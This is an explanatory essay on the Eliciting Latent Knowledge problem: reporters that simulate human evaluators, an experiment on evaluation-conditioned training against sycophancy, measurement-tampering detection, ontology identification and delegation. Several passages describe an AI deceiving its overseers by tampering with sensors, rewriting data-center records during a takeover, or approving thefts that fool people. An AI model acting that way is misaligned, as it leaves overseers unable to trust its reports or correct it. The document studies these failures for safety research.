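If gradient descent learns more efficiently than science does, people could try using it on their own beliefs. This is imitative generalization, which Christiano first called "learning the prior". A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner starts with before seeing the data. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano thought that neural networks start from the wrong prior, one that doesn't capture what people believe, and he wanted to give them a better one. More than a few details still needed working out, according to the same notes.

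In Christiano and colleagues' version, the procedure considers changes people could make to their own Bayes net. Asking people to try each change would take far too long, so a model learns to imitate how a person with AI assistance would predict the video after adopting a given change. A search then looks for the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes people consider improbable. An operator adopts the selected change, runs the vault and labels the scenes.

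Human judgment enters through the penalty, which matters less as the amount of data grows. Suppose that the video can go one of two ways at each of 100 points, and that people can now only guess, so they give each actual outcome a probability of 0.5. A proposed change would raise this to 0.6, making the outcomes 1.2 times as likely at each point and 1.2 to the power of 100, or about 83 million, times as likely over all 100. The change scores better overall unless people think it more than 83 million times less probable than what they believe now. With 200 points, the factor is about 7 quadrillion. Over the amount of video that a predictor trains on, people's sense of what is plausible may count for little against a change that predicts well.

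Imitative generalization closes the gap between the 60 regularities and the 100, because the search can use as much computation as the predictor's training did. An operator who adopts the result could stage thefts that no feasible amount of science would have revealed. But the best-predicting network may have no variables for "diamond" or "robber", which is the ontology mismatch again. In that case the operator can predict the video but can't label a theft.

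According to the Alignment Research Center, debate and amplification run into the same problem as imitative generalization. If the best plans come from opaque learned models, they also have to search for hypotheses that people can use. The best hypotheses then turn out to be opaque predictors, and somebody still has to get those predictors to answer questions.

### From one evaluator to a sequence

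Whoever writes the labels, some reporter can predict what that labeler would write and match an honest reporter on the training set. With better labels, it has to simulate someone better informed, so it misses fewer kinds of theft. That would be a real gain for anyone running an actual vault, though it doesn't count as progress under ARC's worst-case method.

Several entrants in ARC's contest proposed training a model on judgments from a series of evaluators, H(1), H(2) and so on, each more careful than the last. H(1) might glance at the video, H(2) might study it for an hour, and later evaluators might draw on years of research, until the judgments are correct. Developers can only obtain evaluations up to some H(N). They train the model on all of these and hope that it continues the series to the truth, or at least to H(K) for some very large K.

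The Alignment Research Center objects that training could instead produce a simulator of H(M), for some M larger than N. Suppose the developers can pay for a week of study per scene, but the model learns to answer as someone would after a year. This reporter would miss any theft that would fool people even after a year of study. In ARC's main counterexamples, simulating some such H(M) is simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge, so training does not favor the translator.

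Developers could attach the number n to every label. Early evaluators make mistakes that later ones avoid, so a simulator of H(M) would do badly on data marked n = 1. The model has to learn how the judgments change with n, and the developers can then ask it for the judgment at a very large n.

ARC replies that the simplest way to fit such data is probably to model how the labels were produced, given the number attached to them. No real evaluation ever had the number one million. If that number appears next to a scene, the most likely explanation is an accident, such as a typing error, so the model may predict whatever label would accompany a typing error.

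### If H(M) is never wrong

H(M) does harm only where it is wrong. If it is always right about the questions the owner needs answered, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, a reporter that simulates it approves no thefts. The reporter is still a simulator, but whenever the predictor is right, it answers those questions as a direct translator would. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it requires an evaluator who would make mistakes somewhere. The Alignment Research Center notes that the strongest form of human simulator may give the right answer to every question.

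It is hard to see how developers would know they were in this situation. They choose N, but training determines M. To be safe for any M, they would need every evaluator after H(N) to be reliable, including H(N+1), which is barely better than the evaluation they can already carry out. If H(N+1) is reliable, ordinary evaluation is almost good enough and ELK adds little. If only much later evaluators are reliable, the developers need a reason to expect training to produce an M that large, and the labels don't provide one.

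The "never wrong" standard is also hard to meet when a search chooses the plans, because a large enough search will find the one plan in a billion that fools the evaluator.

The standard is easier to meet if the evaluator may refuse to judge. The owner can then reject every plan that H(M) doesn't approve, so H(M) only has to avoid approving bad ones. It could do this without understanding how the theft works, as long as it recognizes that it doesn't understand the plan. But the owner would also reject good plans that are hard to understand. That would be a serious loss in the world ARC worries about, where plans that people can't follow turn out to be very effective.

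Another hopeful case is an H(M) so complex that translating the predictor's knowledge is simpler than simulating H(M). A training method that favors simpler reporters would then favor the translator. ARC says this would take a new argument for why the better evaluator is complex and how that complexity could matter in predicting the training labels. The troublesome evaluators are fallible but still simple enough to simulate.

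### Training on descriptions of the evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests a version of the labeled sequence on small language models. Each training prompt accurately describes the evaluator, and the final test describes a better one. Two control models show whether the descriptions matter. One trains on the same data without descriptions, and the other trains with the descriptions shuffled at random.

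In the arithmetic task, a user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem and the model must say whether it is correct. The evaluator has a suggestibility score, s. If the user is wrong, the model earns 1 for saying so and s for agreeing. If the user is right, the model earns 0 for disagreeing and the larger of 1 and s for agreeing. During training s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, which the prompt expressed as a suggestibility level from 33% to 100%. In the final test, the prompt gave a level of 0%, which describes an evaluator who gives no reward for agreeing with a wrong answer.

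The political task used 3,240 pairs of prompts on opposing sides of an issue. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training answers in four editorial styles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with good answers for the favored side and weak ones for the other. The final test asked for answers that would satisfy an unbiased evaluator who treats all viewpoints with equal rigor. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 1,350 new pairs for even-handedness. Because the judge may favor text from its own family of models, the researchers treat the political scores as evidence of the direction of an effect but not its exact size.

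| Result | Before training | No description | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political answers | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Wrong sums that the model approved | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on sums | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

Correct descriptions helped in both tasks and shuffled ones did not, so the benefit came from the content of the descriptions. In the political task, however, the original model scored higher on even-handedness than any of the trained models. Training on the biased data lowered its score by about 32 points, and the descriptions recovered 15 of them. The model evidently had a working idea of fairness before the experiment, and the descriptions helped it keep part of that idea. The original model also refused far more often than the one trained with correct descriptions, though.

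The arithmetic result is less stable than its average suggests. In six of nine training runs, the model learned to follow the description closely, but in the other three it stayed as sycophantic as it was at the start. The standard deviation of accuracy was 19 points.

The reward scheme also made the final step, from 33% to 0%, smaller than it looks. Agreeing with a wrong sum gets more reward than correcting it only when s is above 1. Since s averaged 1 in training, a model without descriptions would get about as much reward by always agreeing as by correcting the user. A model that could read the description did best by correcting the user whenever the stated level was below about 67%, as it was in roughly half of the training prompts. At 0%, the model only had to extend a rule that training had already rewarded. ARC's problem is different because every available evaluator misses the theft.

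In both tasks, the strongest evaluator existed only as a sentence or a percentage that people had to think of and write into the prompt. They could also check whether it worked. During training, the researchers chose among saved versions of the arithmetic models using a test at s = 0.25, inside the held-out range. Such a test is easy to score because anybody can add two digits.

The main argument for the method is that people may find it easier to describe their feedback accurately than to give feedback that reflects exactly what they want. This seems right for known weaknesses, since a developer can know that raters enjoy flattery without being able to spot every flattering answer. The method helps less when people don't know what they are missing, because the description would have to cover a kind of mistake nobody has noticed.

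*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* also discusses a worry close to ARC's, that a model might use the description only as a clue to which real evaluation is happening and ignore a description that matches none. The researchers expect even hypothetical standards to influence models to some extent, because any information about the evaluator is useful to a model, but they say they are uncertain. Their six successful runs are mild evidence for their expectation, since those models responded to a level they had never seen. But 0% is a natural extension of a scale that runs from 33% to 100%, while a perfect judge of burglaries that humans can't understand is a much stranger thing to ask for.

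### Simulated vaults

Developers could do without human labelers by training in a simulation, where the software records the diamond's location. A scene could then have a correct label even if it fooled every human observer.

The Alignment Research Center doubts that anyone can build simulations that are varied and realistic enough. A predictor trained only on simulations would probably perform worse than one trained on the real world. If the predictor trains on both, the reporter might translate honestly in the simulated vaults but not in real ones. Better machine learning could produce more realistic simulators, but these would also be learned models. Their knowledge of the diamond's location would be encoded somewhere in a large set of numbers, and extracting it would require solving ELK.

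### More evidence for the evaluator

Other proposals keep the same evaluator but provide more evidence. The simplest one in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is to hold back a second set of cameras or microphones, which the predictor doesn't have to forecast, and show their readings to the people who label the scenes. ARC replies that a human simulator can predict those readings too, then give the answer people would reach from all of them. It might find the hidden sensors, or guess where the owner put them from the owner's past behavior. If it isn't sure whether a sensor exists, it can assume that one does and include the reading it would give.

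A more ambitious version installs sensors at random and trains a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. People could then ask what thousands of sensors would have shown without building them. But every description in training belonged to a real sensor. Given a description of one that doesn't exist, the model may treat the description as a sign that something odd has happened to the dataset, instead of predicting what the sensor would have shown. Some tampering would also fool any sensor. ARC imagines tiny machines that replace the objects in the room and imitate them closely enough to simulate the crack and produce a yolk when somebody breaks a fake egg.

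People could also investigate afterwards, using an AI that suggests experiments to expose tampering, such as building an X-ray machine. But an experiment can itself involve tampering and so make an innocent vault look suspicious. One remedy is to count the steps needed to produce a suspicious result, assuming that revealing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. ARC gives a case where this fails. Suppose tampering for 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. A simple attempt takes 200 steps and can be exposed in 10. After 3,100 steps of tampering, exposing it takes 300 steps, more than the 200 needed for a simple attempt from scratch, so the most heavily compromised vault looks no more suspicious than an untouched one.

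Experiments offer some support for using several sensors. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* describes a network that predicts a group of measurements, with a probe on its last layer. The probe learns to tell trusted cases, where people vouch that nothing abnormal happened, from cases where the measurements contradict one another and somebody must have tampered. Sometimes it then also recognizes cases where tampering has made all the measurements agree. People could not have labeled these cases for training, but the contradictory ones can serve as a substitute.

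This depends on the two kinds being similar. The Alignment Research Center describes a plan where they would differ. The AI begins by installing a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. If any of those actions were changed, the AI would lose power and no tampering would occur, so there is no clumsy version of the plan to learn from.

The remaining option is to make the sensors harder to corrupt than the diamond is to protect. AI systems could help design the sensors and look for weaknesses. Judges would only have to decide whether a particular record of actions and observations might involve tampering, so they would not need a sensor that reliably detects a takeover. They could reject any record with an avoidable oddity. The Alignment Research Center thinks it very plausible that recursive reward modeling could work this way, if teams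 of people and AI can defend the sensors against attackers with better predictors.

ARC still has two reservations. First, the predictor may treat a "sensor reading" as whatever ends up in a data center file, which a successful takeover could rewrite no matter how good the sensors were. Second, ARC is frightened by a world in which the most capable AI systems would all tamper with their sensors if they could, and only the defenders' physical advantage stops them. One mistaken assumption about that advantage, or an outside shock, could be enough to remove this protection.

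## Human concepts in the questions asked

In a simulated vault, software would record the diamond's location, so people would not have to label scenes. Someone would still have to tell the software which objects count as diamonds. The meaning of "Is the diamond in the room?" depends on a human model of the world, in which diamonds and rooms are variables. A reporter has to answer in those variables, so it needs the relevant part of the human model even if no one labels a scene.

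Christiano and colleagues can't say precisely how the predictor's variables determine the human ones, or even why any functions should connect them. Informally, they suggest that the predictor forecasts well, and the human network passably, because each network corresponds in some way to reality. Direct translation would then go from the predictor's variables to the real things they stand for, and from those things to the human variables. It would fail wherever people had a variable for something that doesn't exist.

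### Models with different basic concepts

In this literature, an ontology is the set of basic things and properties that a model uses to represent the world. In ARC's usual example of an ontology mismatch, people think in terms of rigid bodies, simple fluids and some complicated stuff they don't quite understand, while the AI represents the world as atoms and empty space. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but don't expect this mismatch to occur. If it did, they think people could probably track how the atoms make up familiar objects, which would make the honest translation easier to identify.

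A predictor could also use concepts at a higher level than human ones. It might make long-term forecasts from alien principles of sociology, about how ideas and societies develop, without representing what any individual person wants or believes. An owner who asked this predictor whether a guard is loyal would be asking about something it doesn't compute when it makes forecasts. The predictor might still be good at predicting what people say about the guard, and a reporter could simply give that prediction as its answer.

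ARC worries most about a mismatch too messy to describe as higher-level or lower-level. The predictor might mix rules about how to think with beliefs about the world, or reason from a tangle of correlations with no hierarchy. As evidence that this could happen, Christiano and colleagues pointed in 2021 to large language models, in which researchers recognized some computations but failed to recognize many others. They also consider it plausible that such models mostly use human concepts, but they don't think anyone knows enough to be confident of that.

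### Cells and gliders

The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is simple enough to show a mismatch exactly. It takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, and a dead cell with exactly three comes alive. All other cells die or stay dead.

Christiano and colleagues imagine people who live in a world that consists of such a grid but who see only how many cells are alive in each large block of it. They know nothing about cells and explain the changing counts with a short list of objects. Type B adds three to a count and moves back and forth, while type D adds five and moves diagonally. When the counts confuse them, they call whatever is there "active" if it grows and shrinks at random and "stable" if it stays still. This model works fairly well. For example, if there is a D at position (4, 10) at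 step 30, they can predict that it will be at (5, 11) at step 34.

In Conway's Game of Life, a glider is a pattern of five live cells, with one in the top row, one in the next row and three in the row below. Four steps later, the same shape appears one cell further along the diagonal. Cells live or die in place, and four of the five live cells are now different ones. The glider that people track from step to step is not part of the game's rules.

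The predictor in this example uses the rules of the grid. It considers complete histories of the grid, discards those that don't fit the observed counts, and rescales the probabilities of the rest so they add up to 1. To find the probability of a D at some place and time, the direct translator looks up the cell pattern for D and adds up the probabilities of the remaining histories that contain that pattern at that place and time. The human simulator extracts the counts, works out which objects a person would infer from them, and reports the probability the person would give for the D.

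As an example with invented numbers, suppose the remaining histories with a glider at the place in question have a total probability of 20%. In the other 80%, a different arrangement of cells produces the same counts. People have never heard of this arrangement and are 99% sure they are looking at a glider. The direct translator reports 20% and the human simulator reports 99%. Both are answering a question about gliders, a concept that only people use.

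The right answer is clear here because ARC wrote the dictionary between objects and cell patterns. Its code for the direct translator calls a function that returns the cell pattern for a given object, and anyone who knows both the objects and the cells could write that function. But with a real predictor, nobody knows both. ARC uses the term "ontology identification" for finding the correspondence when the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model of this general kind.

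The dictionary can also become very long. If an object consists of 10,000 cells, its entry has to specify every cell, and the translator has to check them all. The human description may still be "moves in a straight line at speed 2". Christiano and colleagues assume that the human model grows more slowly than the number of cells. For large enough objects, the direct translator is then both more complicated and slower than the human simulator, so a training method that favors simple or fast reporters would wrongly choose the human simulator.

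### Earlier versions of the problem

ARC credits earlier researchers with identifying the underlying problem, which they described in terms of an agent's goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that learns classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms, and in that case the goal would no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

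Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because programmers care about the environment, and an agent could manipulate any signal that stands in for it. The SmartVault's owner has the same problem with the camera.

De Blanc instead looks for a map, φ, from the states of the new model to those of the old one, and a map back, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. The value of a new state is then the value that the old goal gives to the old state or states it maps to. The tables T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ give the probability that action x leads from one state to another in the old and new models. A good pair of maps makes φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ close to T₁ˣ, so translating a state into the old model, acting there and translating back gives nearly the same result as acting in the new model. The same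 should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of sensor readings should match. De Blanc searches for the maps that minimize the total discrepancy. This is a version of bisimulation, a computer science term for two systems that can each simulate the other.

In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns there are five squares. The best map from ten runs of the search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. Under this map, the agent still wants to stand at the right end.

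No person labeled the squares, but a programmer wrote the old model and the goal, and de Blanc judged the result by intuition. The right end seemed most plausible to him, one square short of it was a stretch, and anything else was counterintuitive.

Suppose the diamond is gone from the vault, but tampering makes everything look as it would if the diamond were safe. Christiano and colleagues point out that bisimulation scores best by mapping this situation to "the diamond is safe", the answer ARC fears, because that reproduces the human model's predictions exactly. So even without human labels, human mistakes enter through the model that the method tries to match. De Blanc didn't claim to have a general solution, and he described the method as ad hoc and too demanding for large models.

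The reference article *ontology identification* describes the problem using an AI meant to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, but this definition can fail if the programmers know nothing about nuclear physics and allow the AI to consider only universes of indivisible atoms. The AI's simplest explanation for quantum experiments would then be that a giant computer made of such atoms simulates quantum physics and controls its camera, so it would try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer. The common-sense solution is to redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons, which the article calls utility rebinding, but it gives no formula for doing this. According to the article, the trouble would probably start well before an AI discovers new physics, as soon as it finds a more efficient way to represent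 diamonds.

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* applies the same idea to human values. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of people they will never meet, all of which are latent variables in a human model, inferred from sense data. They want these things to be in a good state, not just to believe that they are. If somebody wants ghosts to be happy, an AI can't use the human model without making bad predictions, but the wish may not refer to anything outside that model. Wentworth is more hopeful about trees, because an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one, and even an alien could notice that pattern. Christiano and colleagues regard Wentworth's problem as essentially the same as ontology identification.

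### Narrow questions and hard cases

ARC avoids many of these difficulties by keeping to narrow elicitation, where the questions use familiar concepts and have clear answers. The AI doesn't have to teach people new concepts, and it may leave out events they have no way to ask about.

Christiano and colleagues most want to know why things look the way they do. If a recording shows people leading ordinary lives, the ordinary explanation is that they are safe and the camera works. But the camera might be pointed at a moving picture, or the people might be automata or paid actors. A moving picture could show almost anything, so it would show people going about their business only if somebody deliberately made it do so. The reporter needs to rule such explanations in or out, but it doesn't need to describe them. ARC would even accept "it just happened by chance" as an account of a kidnapping in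 which a double replaced the victim, provided that the reporter didn't say this was the same person having a normal day.

One of ARC's hard cases adapts the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship stays the same ship as people replace its planks. In ARC's version, people ask an AI that sees only constantly changing fields whether this is the chair somebody sat on a minute ago. The AI should say yes, because the human idea of a lasting chair explains why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. If someone swapped the chair for a copy in between, saying that it looks the same because nothing happened to it would be clearly wrong. That explanation would also be wrong if someone replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, although people could argue about whether the result was the same chair. The answer depends on human concepts, and ARC requires an answer only about the part on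 which people agree.

In the flu case, people wrongly believe that miasma, or bad air, causes the flu, while the AI's model contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party in the way people attribute to miasma, ARC wants the AI to answer that miasma was present. If a terrorist poisoned all ten, the answer should be no, even though people would infer miasma from the same evidence. Miasma here means whatever actually causes the pattern people observe. Such an answer is faithful to the question but could mislead people about what to do, since they would go on fighting bad smells. ARC would not accept the case as a counterexample to a training strategy, because the human idea of miasma is too limited to support clear statements.

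Suppose an AI builds a strawberry from scratch. ARC doesn't require an answer to "Is that really a strawberry?", because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count. The owner can instead ask where the object came from. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of another plant. Traced back far enough, this history reaches a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual, and nobody disputes that it was a strawberry plant. The object the AI built has no such history. The answer still depends on a human concept, but people apply that concept to a case they know well.

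The last case involves tiny machines in Bob's brain. Alice asks him for a random number from 1 to 10, and he says 7 because the machines altered the electrical field around one of his neurons. ARC accepts "randomness" as the explanation, since people have no better one for why anybody says 7. If Alice had asked for the capital of France, and a machine had worked out "Paris" and made Bob say it, people would normally explain his answer by saying he had learned it. ARC would not accept that explanation, because it would be false. The limits of human understanding therefore determine which machines the reporter has to reveal. This is the least comfortable of the four answers, because whoever controls the machines could steer Bob through choices that look random.

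### Leaving the hard questions to later people

People can't use narrow answers to judge whether a plan will be good for the world in a hundred years. Christiano and colleagues suggest leaving that judgment to a chain of future delegates. A person would use the reporter to judge only the next 24 hours, and would choose which possible version of tomorrow's self to trust with the next decision. If tomorrow's self misses a meal when the AI leaves the door unlocked and gets fed when the AI locks it, the person picks the future with the locked door. The chosen self then picks a delegate for the following day, and so on. After many rounds, the AI chooses its present action according to how much the final delegate would like it. The AI has to predict all of these later choices, since the people who would make them don't exist yet.

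One assumption ARC states for this plan is that an AI can fairly easily keep people safe and reasonably happy while it carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open on their behalf. Better answers from a reporter can't make this true. If keeping people safe took a lot of resources, rivals who neglected it could get ahead, and wiser people in the future might have nothing left to decide.

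People also have to accept a future in which AI systems attend to what present morality considers the basics and leave everything else for later. Anyone who thinks present morality overlooks a grave wrong, as past morality did with slavery, has reason to object. ARC's choice of a default is a moral judgment, though a modest one.

The proposal also assumes that the AI can do basic reasoning about what people want. It must predict that they would be unhappy to find themselves powerless, but not what they would conclude about ethics. This seems easy for a system that can plan elaborate thefts. This step requires predicting what a person would say, which is a fault in a reporter but acceptable here as long as the predicted person gets honest answers about the facts.

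The proposal relies mostly on the people in the chain. ARC assumes that they are basically reasonable, but even reasonable people make mistakes. In a hypothetical case where each daily handover has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an error that no later delegate can correct, the chance of at least one such error over 50 years, or about 18,250 handovers, is about 17%. If the chance per handover is 1 in 10,000, the 50-year chance is about 84%.

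Christiano and colleagues reply that people already live this way, since each day's choices shape who they will be tomorrow. That is a fair point about ordinary errors, but nobody in ordinary life searches a million versions of tomorrow for the one a person would like best. Such a search favors futures that look good to that person, just as the search in the vault favors plans whose videos look good. ARC touches on this in a note about "adverse selection", in which the delegate a person picks is unusually likely to choose badly, and suggests delegating to a range of people instead of a single favorite.

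Honest answers to narrow questions don't prevent this kind of steering. In ARC's example, a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. A reporter would have had nothing wrong to report at any point. ARC's tentative remedy relies on such outcomes being rare. If the person would have been equally happy to watch any of 1,000 advertisements, and 999 of them led to a later self who thought the paperclips were a bad idea, the AI should follow the judgment of those 999 later selves.

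The remedy can fail when normal conditions are rare. Suppose most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, and ordinary air is one of the few that don't. An average over all the mixtures would then favor the conclusions of people who had gone mad. ARC would make an exception for conditions close to those that people have adapted to, but a person or an AI would have to judge which conditions those are. The remedy also depends on the AI answering questions about what would have happened otherwise, and Christiano and colleagues think getting it to do so may remain an open problem even if someone solves narrow ELK.

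The argument from delegation makes it plausible that narrow answers are enough, but only together with other methods that nobody has worked out. People judge distant consequences poorly, so the argument relies instead on their judgment of a single day's events, which is much better. Its remaining weakness is that people can't tell when somebody is changing them.

### Whether the meaning can stay human and the answer not

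Depending on people for the meaning of a question seems different from depending on them for the answer. In the Game of Life, people define what counts as a D, but whether one is present depends on the cells. The direct translator corrects people's estimate from 99% to 20% without changing the concept. *The Pointers Problem* makes the same distinction when it separates what people value from their estimate of it. An owner who asks about a diamond wants to know about the diamond, and an answer in terms the owner doesn't understand would be useless. On this view, human concepts do no harm, and no one else could have the authority to say what the owner meant.

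A change of ontology can force a choice that the old concept never settled. Take 10 kilograms of diamond made from carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. If "carbon" means any nucleus with six protons, the room contains 10 kilograms of diamond. If it means the kind of atom people had in mind before they knew about neutrons, the room may contain none. Everyone agrees on the physical facts, so the answer depends on which meaning people choose. The choice can also matter morally. According to *ontology identification*, once people redefine "person" in terms of parts of the brain and mental abilities, the new definition implicitly determines how much chimpanzees matter.

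How often the choice of meaning affects the answer depends on how the AI's model of the world relates to the human one. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, discusses the problem using categories that philosophers of science apply to relations between theories. In a reduction, such as that of temperature to the movement of atoms, a human term has a definite counterpart, so people can fix its meaning without affecting the answer. If the models are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common measure, every translation involves a choice. Friedl and colleagues (2026) exclude such cases from their theorems by assuming that the agent and the developers share variables.

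*Implications of automated ontology identification* describes a puzzle about a hypothetical method that learns the whole translation from a limited set of human answers to objective questions. If the translation also requires an understanding of human values, the method must have got that understanding from somewhere other than the answers. A skeptical reader replies that it came from assuming that a true boundary exists. If so, that assumption contains a value judgment that nobody made openly.

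Narrow elicitation is a reasonable response because a stolen diamond is a clear case, unlike a lump of carbon-14. In clear cases, depending on human concepts is part of what makes an answer address the owner's question. The dependence becomes a defect when people forget the restriction to clear cases, or when a powerful search finds plans that turn clear cases into borderline ones. ARC replies that if nobody can still tell whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so an owner could reject such a plan without waiting for a definition.

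Even in clear cases, somebody has to recognize the right correspondence. Christiano and colleagues compare the task to one in which aliens who simulate our universe send us the code that runs it and a program that turns the code into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules themselves, but with the code they might match it to familiar things in a few years. The correct match could seem obvious once they found it. Christiano and colleagues don't consider that possibility enough, and want to describe how people would recognize a correct correspondence for any model they might be given.

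## What makes a reporter a direct translator

To identify the right correspondence between the predictor's variables and human concepts, people would have to be able to recognize a direct translator. Every strategy so far assumes that such a reporter differs from the human simulator. ARC says the translator gives what a person *should* believe, while the simulator gives what a person *would* believe. Psychologists could in principle measure what a person would believe, but what a person should believe depends on a standard, and it isn't obvious where that standard comes from.

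### What "should" refers to

A direct translator reports the predictor's estimates, so its answers can be false. Suppose the predictor mistakes a delivery for a robbery and gives a 90% chance that someone has taken a diamond that never moved. The direct translator reports 90%. Christiano and colleagues accept this. When a human operator stages a theft that fools the predictor too, they expect the translator to answer wrongly and be penalized in training. A reporter could instead be held to the truth itself, since people should presumably believe that the diamond is gone if it is gone. But that would require checking the predictor against the world, which amounts to redoing the predictor's science.

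Defining what people should believe as what they would believe if they had the predictor's information comes closer, but it assumes they could understand that information. A vault owner who received a printout of a few billion activations would learn nothing about the diamond without understanding the printout, and anyone who understands it already has the translation. If the owner understands only part of it, the standard becomes the opinion of a better-informed evaluator, which a simulator can imitate.

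Under the remaining definition, from the Bayes net example, a direct translator uses the right functions to turn the predictor's variables into human ones, and a person should believe the result. The definition therefore depends on which functions count as right. For example, an owner in 1763 might keep a piece of jade in the vault, a century before anyone knew that the word covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The predictor predicts that a plan will turn the owner's jadeite into nephrite. One function reports that the jade is still there, which fits how people used the word in 1763. Another reports that it is gone, which is what the owner might say after learning about the two minerals. A more careful reporter could say that the jade is still there and add that this answer leaves out something the owner has no words for. The predictor itself doesn't determine which of these answers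 the owner should get.

### Signs that a model knew better

ARC gets by without defining the right functions because it defines success negatively. A solution is a model that never gives an answer A when it unambiguously "knows" that another answer, A′, is better. In place of a definition of "knows", Christiano and colleagues list signs that together strongly suggest it:

- The question is plainly about something in the world, which they call Z, both in this case and in the relevant training examples.
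- A and A′ are far apart compared with any uncertainty about Z or vagueness in its definition.
- Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The AI can predict how people talk about Z, including in hypothetical cases. It would also answer correctly wherever people could work out Z, if that lowered its loss.
- Z matters to the AI's original task, so different outputs would score well if Z were different.
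- Some feature of the AI's computation is robustly correlated with Z, and the AI does better because of that correlation.
- In this particular case, the AI's output scores much better than it would have if A had been right, and the same feature is the reason.

The example of a theft hidden by a frozen camera image fits the list well if the owner asks whether the camera shows what is happening in the room. The predictor forecasts a still picture, and the forecast is right because the camera froze. A working camera would have shown the robber, and the forecast would have been wrong.

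The list fits less well when the owner asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal. If the robber had fled without touching the diamond, the camera would have recorded the same video and the same forecast would have scored just as well, so the last sign is missing. A predictor under pressure to save computation might never compute which stone is on the pedestal. ARC's example still works, because ARC doesn't treat the signs as necessary and a predictor that follows the robber step by step would compute the answer along the way. But the missing sign is a reason for owners to ask about tampering as well as about diamonds.

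The signs aren't strictly sufficient either. A breaker could describe a case that has all of them but where the model still doesn't seem to have known, and the builder would then argue about whether it did. Christiano and colleagues say they can't define the signs precisely or test for them in an arbitrary situation, so they leave the verdict to human judgment.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" defends its reliance on human judgment by pointing out that nobody has yet had to make a difficult one. The human simulator gives wrong answers even to simple questions about scenes the predictor understands well. The report expects research to have come a long way by the time people can seriously debate whether an AI really knew something. This is a good defense of a method for rejecting strategies, since one clear failure is enough to reject a strategy. But to accept one, somebody has to be confident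 that none of the unclear cases is a failure.

The defense also benefits from the game taking place on paper. The breaker invents the world, so everyone who judges the round already knows that the robber took the diamond and which variable records it. Nobody starts with this knowledge about a trained network. Suppose researchers find a feature that is active in 95% of scenes with a theft and 10% of scenes without one, and that one scene in 100 contains a theft. When the feature is active, the chance of a theft is only about 9%. If the feature were active in just 1% of scenes without a theft, the chance would be about 49%. Whether a network "knew better" when its reporter called the diamond safe depends on how high this chance must be for the correlation to count as robust, and ARC gives no threshold. To measure how often the feature is active in scenes with and without a theft, the researchers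 must already know which scenes contained one.

### Dictionaries that make the teacher right

A translator is a reporter that looks up the predictor's variables through a dictionary and never changes the result to please anyone. No known training method is guaranteed to produce one. According to an objection from mathematical logic, even if training always produced a translator, it could still look up the wrong variables.

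In logic, an interpretation assigns things to words, and a set of sentences is usually true under many interpretations. Training a translator resembles searching for an interpretation that assigns the predictor's internal states to words and makes the teacher's answers true. When people translate between two languages, speakers of both can object to a bad translation, but here only the teacher can.

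Take a predictor with four on-off variables, whose meanings the reader knows but the training procedure doesn't.

| Scene | a: diamond on pedestal | b: stone in picture | c: robber in room | d: alarm sounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clumsy theft | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Robber caught at the door | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Owner removes the diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theft with a glass copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

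A teacher watches the first four scenes and correctly labels whether the diamond is on the pedestal and whether there is a robber. The intended dictionary uses *a* for the diamond and *c* for the robber. But *b* matches *a* in all four scenes, and *d* matches *c*, so a dictionary that uses *b* and *d* also gives correct answers in all four. In the glass-copy theft, the intended dictionary leads to the answer that there is a robber and no diamond, while the other leads to the answer that there is a diamond and no robber. The reporter with the wrong dictionary still looks up two variables, as a translator should, and contains no model of a person.

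More complicated dictionaries fit too. Four on-off variables have 16 combinations, and the teacher has labeled four of them. A rule for "diamond" can give either answer on each of the other 12, so 2¹² = 4,096 rules fit the labels. As many rules fit for "robber", and pairing them gives about 16.8 million dictionaries. If training keeps only rules that read off a single variable, four dictionaries remain. They are equally simple, so preferring simplicity doesn't narrow them further.

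Labeling more scenes rules out coincidental matches but doesn't correct the teacher's own mistakes. A correct label for the glass-copy theft would eliminate both *b* and *d*, and since few things in the world match each other exactly, enough scenes will separate an alarm from a robber. But a teacher who is fooled by the glass copy will label the diamond safe, and then *b* fits the labels and *a* doesn't.

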